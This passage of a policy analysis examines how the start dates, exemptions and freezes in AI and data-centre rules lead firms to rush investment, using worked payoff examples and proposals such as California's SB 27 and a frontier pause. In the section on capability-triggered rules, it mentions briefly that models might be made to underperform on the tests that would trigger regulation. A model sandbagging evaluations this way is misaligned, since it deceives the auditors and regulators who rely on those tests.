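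AI spending grows so fast that retiming would probably appear as slower growth, not a decline. If the SAFE AI Act took effect at the end of 2028, unusually slow growth in 2029 would suggest retiming only if growth had also been unusually fast in 2027 and 2028. Researchers would need to publish their forecast of normal growth before the rule starts. Otherwise they could later choose a forecast that made retiming appear or disappear.

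Under the EU exemption, developers still selling models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. If many withdraw old models shortly before that deadline, compliance must cost more than those models still earn.

### Rules that governments delayed or dropped

Cancelled rules are useful evidence because cancellation removes the reason to hurry but leaves most other conditions the same. The best example is California's SB 1047, which lawmakers passed in late August 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed on 29 September. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to put safety measures in place before training, including a way to shut the model down. It also covered operators of large computing clusters. Until the veto, a developer that feared the bill had a reason to start training before January 2025.

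Spending kept rising and did not slow down. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $57 billion in the second quarter of 2024, $64 billion in the third and $78 billion in the fourth. Their spending grew 11% in the quarter when the bill passed and 22% in the quarter after the veto.

This counts against a large effect, but not decisively. Deliveries lag orders, so a response to the veto would have appeared in 2025. If developers expected Newsom to veto the bill, as many people did, it never gave them much reason to hurry. Capital spending also includes warehouses and ordinary servers. The start dates of large training runs would be a far better measure, because the bill's main trigger was the start of training.

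The EU's delay of its high-risk rules offers a cleaner comparison. These rules cover AI systems for sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and were due to apply from August 2026. Systems already on the market by then would generally have stayed exempt until their developers significantly changed their design. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it took effect in the summer of 2026. Constantin notes that the same reform did not change the duties for frontier models.

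A company selling recruitment software therefore had a valuable exemption to gain, and then suddenly had more time to qualify for it. If companies had been rushing to qualify, releases of such software should have risen until November 2025 and then slowed, relative to releases of products outside the high-risk rules. Frontier developers should have shown no similar change, because their rules stayed the same. If releases by both groups rose and fell together, demand or cheap finance would explain the pattern better than the AI Act.

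Researchers could apply the same idea to funding. They could record the dates on which strict rules became more or less likely, such as the leak of the 90-day draft in May 2026 or the voluntary accord in September, and compare them with the dates on which labs began raising money. Closing dates are unsuitable because negotiations may have begun months before the news. Labs that fear a rule should start new rounds after news that makes it more likely, even if share prices fall that week, while labs taking advantage of high valuations should start them when prices are high, regardless of what Congress does.

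## How start dates and exemptions change the rush

How much a company gains by hurrying depends largely on when a rule starts, which projects it exempts and what a company must do to qualify for an exemption. Governments control all three, though they can't stop companies from expecting the rule. Most ways of preventing a rush have drawbacks, such as weaker protection, lawsuits or useful projects that nobody builds.

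### How much notice to give

If a rule starts without warning, nobody can reach the trigger event in time. With a few weeks' notice, companies can file applications or release finished models. With one to three years, a company that already has land, power and suppliers can finish a large data centre, but a newcomer that waits four years for a power connection can't. Notice of that length probably concentrates investment in the leading firms the most. Five years' notice would give both companies a chance to finish, so investment might still bunch before the deadline, but the leading firms would have less of an advantage.

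When firms become confident that a rule will take effect matters more than when they first hear of it. In the earlier one-firm example, the firm builds early under a full exemption only if it thinks the rule is more than 75% likely. Few bills in committee are that likely to pass, but a signed law with a later start date is close to certain to take effect. In Arizona, too, most developers applied only once the freeze was law. A legislature can therefore debate a rule for a year and still avoid much of the rush if the rule takes effect soon after passage.

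Companies object to short notice because they need time to hire testers or change equipment, and regulators may not be ready either. California's SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier AI research. The limit would start on 1 April 2027, less than four months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and worry that even April could be too late. However, independent checks of the developers' figures would begin only in October 2028, and the regulator could not audit anyone before then, so a developer willing to break the law could keep rushing its research for another 18 months.

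### Backdating the cut-off

If a government exempts only projects that began before it announced a rule, firms gain nothing by rushing to start projects after the announcement, even if the rule passes a year later. Finance ministries often handle tax changes this way. Similarly, Congress passed an equipment deduction in July 2025 and backdated it to January, so companies that had expected the backdating had no reason to postpone purchases during the debate.

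An early start date can discourage firms from rushing to build even if they think the legislature will probably drop it. Suppose the rule itself is certain, and a firm that builds after the announcement avoids the cost of 40 only if the legislature drops the early date. If the firm sees a 20% chance that the date will survive, building now is worth 10 minus an expected cost of 8, or 2, while waiting is worth 5. The firm waits unless it thinks this chance is below 12.5%.

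Backdating can also delay good projects even if no rule is ever adopted. A firm that would lose 18 by waiting a year builds at once if it expects no rule, because building is worth 10 and waiting is worth only 7 (25 − 18). If it sees a 20% chance of a backdated rule, building is worth 2 and waiting is worth 3, so it waits. There is then an 80% chance that no rule is adopted and the firm has delayed unnecessarily. Developers and their lenders would object to this uncertainty, particularly if a bill were stuck in committee for years.

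Backdating also doesn't prevent a rush before the announcement. If companies learn that governments do this, they have reason to move at the first rumour, as Chinese chip buyers may have done after the US brought forward its October 2023 rule.

### Freezing permits while officials write the rule

A temporary freeze stops companies from reaching the trigger event while the government decides on the permanent rule. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year freeze on permits for data centres expected to draw more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed a narrower order on 14 July. The order pauses discretionary environmental permits for sites above 50 megawatts while the state studies their effects, according to *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale.

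Developers had almost six weeks' warning between the legislature's vote and the order. But rushing is harder when officials control the final step. Under both versions the state had to issue the permit, so filing quickly wouldn't have been enough.

The firm in the example loses nothing from a freeze, because it would have waited a year anyway. Two rivals may even benefit from a freeze that covers both, because neither has to fear that the other will build first. A developer with customers ready to sign or rivals in another state loses much more.

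Developers have gone to court over several local freezes:

- In Hill County, Texas, a developer sought $100 million in damages, arguing that the county lacked the power to impose its freeze. The county withdrew it after two weeks, and the developer later dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees.
- In Chatham County, North Carolina, a developer says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt site after the county confirmed in a zoning permit that the project was allowed.
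- In Imperial County, California, a developer argues that local opposition isn't the "current and immediate threat" that an emergency freeze requires.

Fear of future freezes can also lead developers to do some work earlier. WilmerHale advises developers to obtain key permits and document what they spend in reliance on them, since both may help them claim vested rights later. Developers therefore have a reason to get permits and spend some money early wherever a freeze looks possible, even if nobody has proposed one.

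### Exempting early projects from part of the cost

A government can also reduce the size of the exemption. Suppose early projects escape only a share s of the later cost of 40. If the rule's probability is p, the firm's choices are worth:

- Build now: 10 − 40p(1 − s)
- Wait: 25 − 20p

The firm builds now if p × (40s − 20) is more than 15, where p is the probability of the rule and s is the share of the compliance cost that an early builder is exempt from. Even if the rule is certain, s must be more than 0.875. An exemption from half the cost never makes this firm rush, because an early builder still pays the other 20 whenever the rule arrives, while a firm that waits pays 40 only in the half of cases where its project turns out well, which also averages 20.

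Competition lowers the figure because a developer that builds alone also takes customers from its rival. With two developers, building alone is worth 20 − 40p(1 − s), and if both wait, waiting is still worth 25 − 20p to each.

| Share of the cost that early projects escape | Chance of the rule above which a single firm builds now | Chance above which two rivals no longer both wait |
|---|---|---|
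| 100% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 94% | 31% |
| 87.5% | 100% | 33% |
| 75% | Never | 50% |
| 62.5% | Never | 100% |

If the rule is certain and the exemption covers between 62.5% and 75% of the cost, only one of the two rivals builds. At 70%, a developer that builds alone gains 8, but the other would lose 2 if it built too, so it stays out. A partial exemption can therefore produce a smaller rush than a full one and still leave the market to whichever developer was ready first.

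An exemption that expires is a partial exemption too. Suppose a data centre lasts 20 years, the rule costs the same amount each year, and the owner discounts future costs at 8%. A five-year exemption spares the owner about 41% of the total discounted cost. It would have to last about 15 years to reach 87.5%, or about nine years to reach the 62.5% that matters for two rivals. For short-lived products, the exemption must be much shorter to remain partial, since the EU's two-year exemption could cover a model's whole commercial life. Owners will object when the exemption is about to end, and by then they will have running sites and customers to support their case. If companies expect the government to give in and extend the exemption, it is worth more to them than its legal length implies.

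Phasing in the duties reduces the jump in cost at any one date. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins recommend either this or credits for companies that comply early, to avoid a rush like the one they found in the truck market. If the rule added only 10 to projects started next year and rose to 40 over several years, the firm in the example would wait even if the rule were certain.

But if the duties depend on when a company built its site, sites built during the first few years keep the lighter duties for decades. The government could instead raise the duties for all sites on the same dates, so that no company avoids them by building early. Safety advocates may object to either version. One AI Futures Project forecaster's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is May 2027, and on that forecast a three-year phase-in would finish far too late.

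### What a company must do to qualify

States that are ending tax breaks for data centres tie the cutoff to different events (Parchem, 2026, *Legislation and Administrative Actions Imposing Limitations on Data Center Development*). An Alabama law requires companies to apply by 31 July 2028. In Utah, local governments can't offer large data centres new incentives after 6 May 2027, but agreements they have already approved can continue. In Washington's most populous counties, a tax exemption won't cover equipment that a company first uses on or after 1 July 2038.

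Companies can meet an application deadline at little cost, so it attracts speculative applications, as in Arizona. A non-refundable fee could deter many of these. A $1 million fee would have exceeded the roughly $560,000 that a landowner with a 1% chance of a $1 billion project could expect to save. It would add almost nothing to the cost of a $30 billion site, but would be harder on a small developer planning to invest $50 million.

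Requiring developers to build before a rule's start date to qualify for an exemption prevents a rush to file paperwork, but it can cause a more expensive rush to build. If a rule added $5 billion to the cost of a one-gigawatt site, avoiding it might justify the $2.4 billion in financing needed to finish the site a year early. Only developers with sites already under way could do this, and smaller developers would have good reason to object.

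An exemption for signed contracts would also favour the leaders. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them stretching years ahead. If a rule exempted capacity under contract, much of Anthropic's future supply could qualify without anyone building faster. A government could limit this by counting only money a company has already paid and can't recover.

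### Covering models and data centres that already exist

If the same duties apply to old and new sites from the same date, a company cannot avoid them by building early. This is the most direct way to prevent a rush, and the companies with the most existing capacity will probably object the most. Newcomers should prefer it, since they would otherwise compete against companies with exempt sites.

The costs are highest where owners would have to rebuild. Adding physical security to a finished building can cost far more than including it in the design, and a company that fears such costs may not build at all. Companies may also doubt a threat to close existing sites, so rules on how owners use their chips would probably work better.

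### The case for notice and exemptions

A company that spent money under the old law can reasonably say that it is unfair for the government to change the terms afterwards. The claim is strongest for spending before anyone expected the rule, and weakest for a project begun only to beat the deadline. The government could repay the spending instead of exempting the project. The Chatham County developer's $11 million is about 0.05% of what a 750-megawatt site would cost at Epoch AI's typical figure, so a refund would be far cheaper for the county than a fight over the whole project. Refunds work much less well once the developer has put up the building.

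Companies need time to install new equipment and train inspectors, but a government can give them that time without exempting existing sites. It can give every site two years to comply, including those that opened before the law passed. Companies then gain nothing by building sooner.

Developers can challenge sudden rules as violations of vested rights, takings of property or interference with contracts. WilmerHale expects more such cases and thinks their outcomes will depend heavily on the facts. But a rule that changes how a site must operate starting next year is easier to defend than a penalty for having built it. Courts sometimes uphold retroactive laws too. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the US Supreme Court upheld a tax change that Congress had backdated by more than a year, even though an executor had bought shares specifically to use the loophole it closed.

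The strongest argument for notice is that surprise rules can deter useful investment. If companies learn that the terms may change at any moment, they will demand higher returns before building anything that lasts decades. Chang and colleagues support this worry with their finding that companies cut investment mainly in response to unusual proposals. A government could reduce the damage by committing in advance to a standard procedure, such as using each AI rule's publication date as the cut-off. Companies would then know how the cut-off would be set even if they couldn't predict the rule. This would help only if later governments followed the same procedure.

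### Limits on releases, training and chips

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways to slow frontier AI:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power for outside customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for published safety research, for example 70% and 25%.
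3. A delay, perhaps nine months, before a company can use a new model to help with its own AI research.
4. A limit on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, which outside assessors would estimate.

All four apply to development inside the company. A government could instead limit public releases or the growth of computing capacity, and developers would do different things before each kind of limit started.

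| What the rule limits | What a developer could do beforehand | What it would keep | How to remove the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Release a finished model early | Sales of that model | Cover models already on sale |
| Training and research | Train models, run experiments and generate data | The models, results and data | Start at once, or limit how the company uses them |
| Growth in capacity | Buy chips and finish data centres | A larger starting point | Measure growth from a date before the announcement |

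Release limits are the easiest to get ahead of, but they would probably shift the least investment because companies could keep training. They may also intensify the race to develop models internally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that learn about each other's progress only after a delay. A firm can speed up during that time without its rivals noticing, so a longer delay makes it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace. A long review before each release could have this effect, unless developers also had to disclose their internal progress.

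The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the proposal, the Center couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. If a rush led several developers to submit models at once, some might be released before the Center had finished testing them.

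Limits on training target something closer to the danger, but a developer can keep what it learns before the limits start. A limit on capacity growth, like the one the SAFE AI Act would allow, gives developers the most reason to spend early. Backdating the starting point would remove that incentive, but it would also help the largest developers keep their lead. If one developer has 100,000 chips and another has 10,000, and each may grow by 50% a year, the first can stay ten times as large. An equal ceiling for everyone would let the smaller one catch up, though the larger one would surely object.

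### The delay before a pacing rule starts

A limit on catastrophic risk takes time to prepare, because outside assessors must be in place and have access to a company before they can estimate its risk. If the government announced a limit for 2029 and did nothing in the meantime, developers would have two years to train models and buy chips. The AI Futures Project proposes starting with the pause, which it thinks the government could impose with almost no preparation, and replacing it with better rules as they become ready.

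Companies might weaken the pause by generating training data early and using it once training resumes. They would need some warning to do much of this, so starting the pause on the day it was announced would limit the problem. But customers and regulators would then have no time to find mistakes in the policy before it took effect.

SB 27 combines a limit on research computing with a delay on using new models for research. The delay runs from the last change to a model's weights, and the bill doesn't yet specify its length. If the delay were nine months and covered existing models, a developer could use a model for research on 1 April 2027 only if it had finished the model by 1 July 2026. That is five months before Becker introduced the bill, so nobody can now rush to meet that date. With a three-month delay, the date would be 1 January 2027, which a developer with a nearly finished model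 could still meet.

Developers could do more research before the limit takes effect in April. But in Gan's three-lab model, even an all-out sprint between the bill's introduction and its start would gain a lab less than a month and a half. Lifland and colleagues think the bill could, quite optimistically, provide about a year of extra time, so a sprint would undo only a small part of that.

The exemptions look more damaging. Both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so companies could do their research with smaller models, which keep improving. A large developer might also give a start-up access to its newest model for the research and then use the results. Lifland and colleagues want to remove or revise the exemption for smaller models. As the bill stands, some investment might move from the largest developers to smaller firms, so regulation may not always concentrate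 investment.

Limiting research to a percentage of computing power also gives developers a reason to buy more chips. The AI Futures Project's example leaves 5% for capability research, compared with 50% in Gan's scenario, so a lab would need ten times as many chips to do the same amount of research. If its computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would reach that level in about 20 months, or about 14 if it had doubled its chips before the rule started. The regulator could respond by lowering the percentage or setting an absolute limit, and developers that expected this would have less reason to stockpile.

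The government could instead start the rule when AI reaches a certain level of capability. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should begin around the time AI fully automates software engineering, but its members disagree about whether to start now. Waiting for a milestone gives developers an unknown amount of time to build up capacity. They might also make their models underperform on the tests that would trigger the rule, although the Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. By the time everyone agreed that AI had reached the milestone, AI might have passed more dangerous milestones. The Project therefore recommends trying a 5% to 20% minimum for safety research in the meantime.

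Political support for strict rules has grown quickly. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses SB 27 but writes that he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier, because he feared the government would implement it badly or too aggressively. He lists two OpenAI employees and the commentator Roon as supporters, though Roon likes only some provisions and worries about percentage limits on computing. Mowshowitz expects critics to call the bill a gift to the leading labs, and replies that its main restrictions apply only to those labs.

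Developers also have reason to doubt that the bill will ever apply to them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal law that would override state rules on model development for three years. A lab that expects Congress to pass the federal law has little reason to rearrange its research for April.

### Rules in only some countries

A rule on buildings is easier to escape by moving than a rule on developers. New York's freeze doesn't stop a company from building in another state, and a national freeze wouldn't stop it from building abroad. If a duty adds $1 billion to a $30 billion site, building abroad to avoid it saves money only if the foreign site costs less than about 3% more, but a long freeze could justify paying a much larger premium. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that Congress ensure companies can build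 data centres in America, alongside talks with China on managing the risks of automated AI research.

A rule that applies to a developer wherever it puts its chips closes this route, but doesn't cover foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the US halted AI development, China would need about a year to catch up, which is longer than the current American lead because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. In the model that Gan (2026) builds around this estimate in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader.

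Gan also finds that some national rules, such as a monthly risk limit or a delay on research models, can raise the global chance of catastrophe if the rival keeps racing, even though they reduce the leader's own chance of causing one. Both rules slow the leader most when its capabilities are high, and the rival can then catch up. Minimum shares for customers and safety spread the delay more evenly. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, because the danger is greatest then and better AI can help with safety research. The disagreement depends mostly on whether the rival would slow down too.

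An international pause would avoid this problem, but chips bought before or during the pause could make it harder to maintain. In Gan's example, two countries pause research while their computing power keeps growing. A country that secretly resumed could advance faster and faster, so the other would have less time to respond. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years it would need less than six. The agreement can hold for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If the follower began with as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, less than the roughly 6.9 months the agreement requires. A long delay between announcing the pause and starting it would give the follower time to buy more chips.
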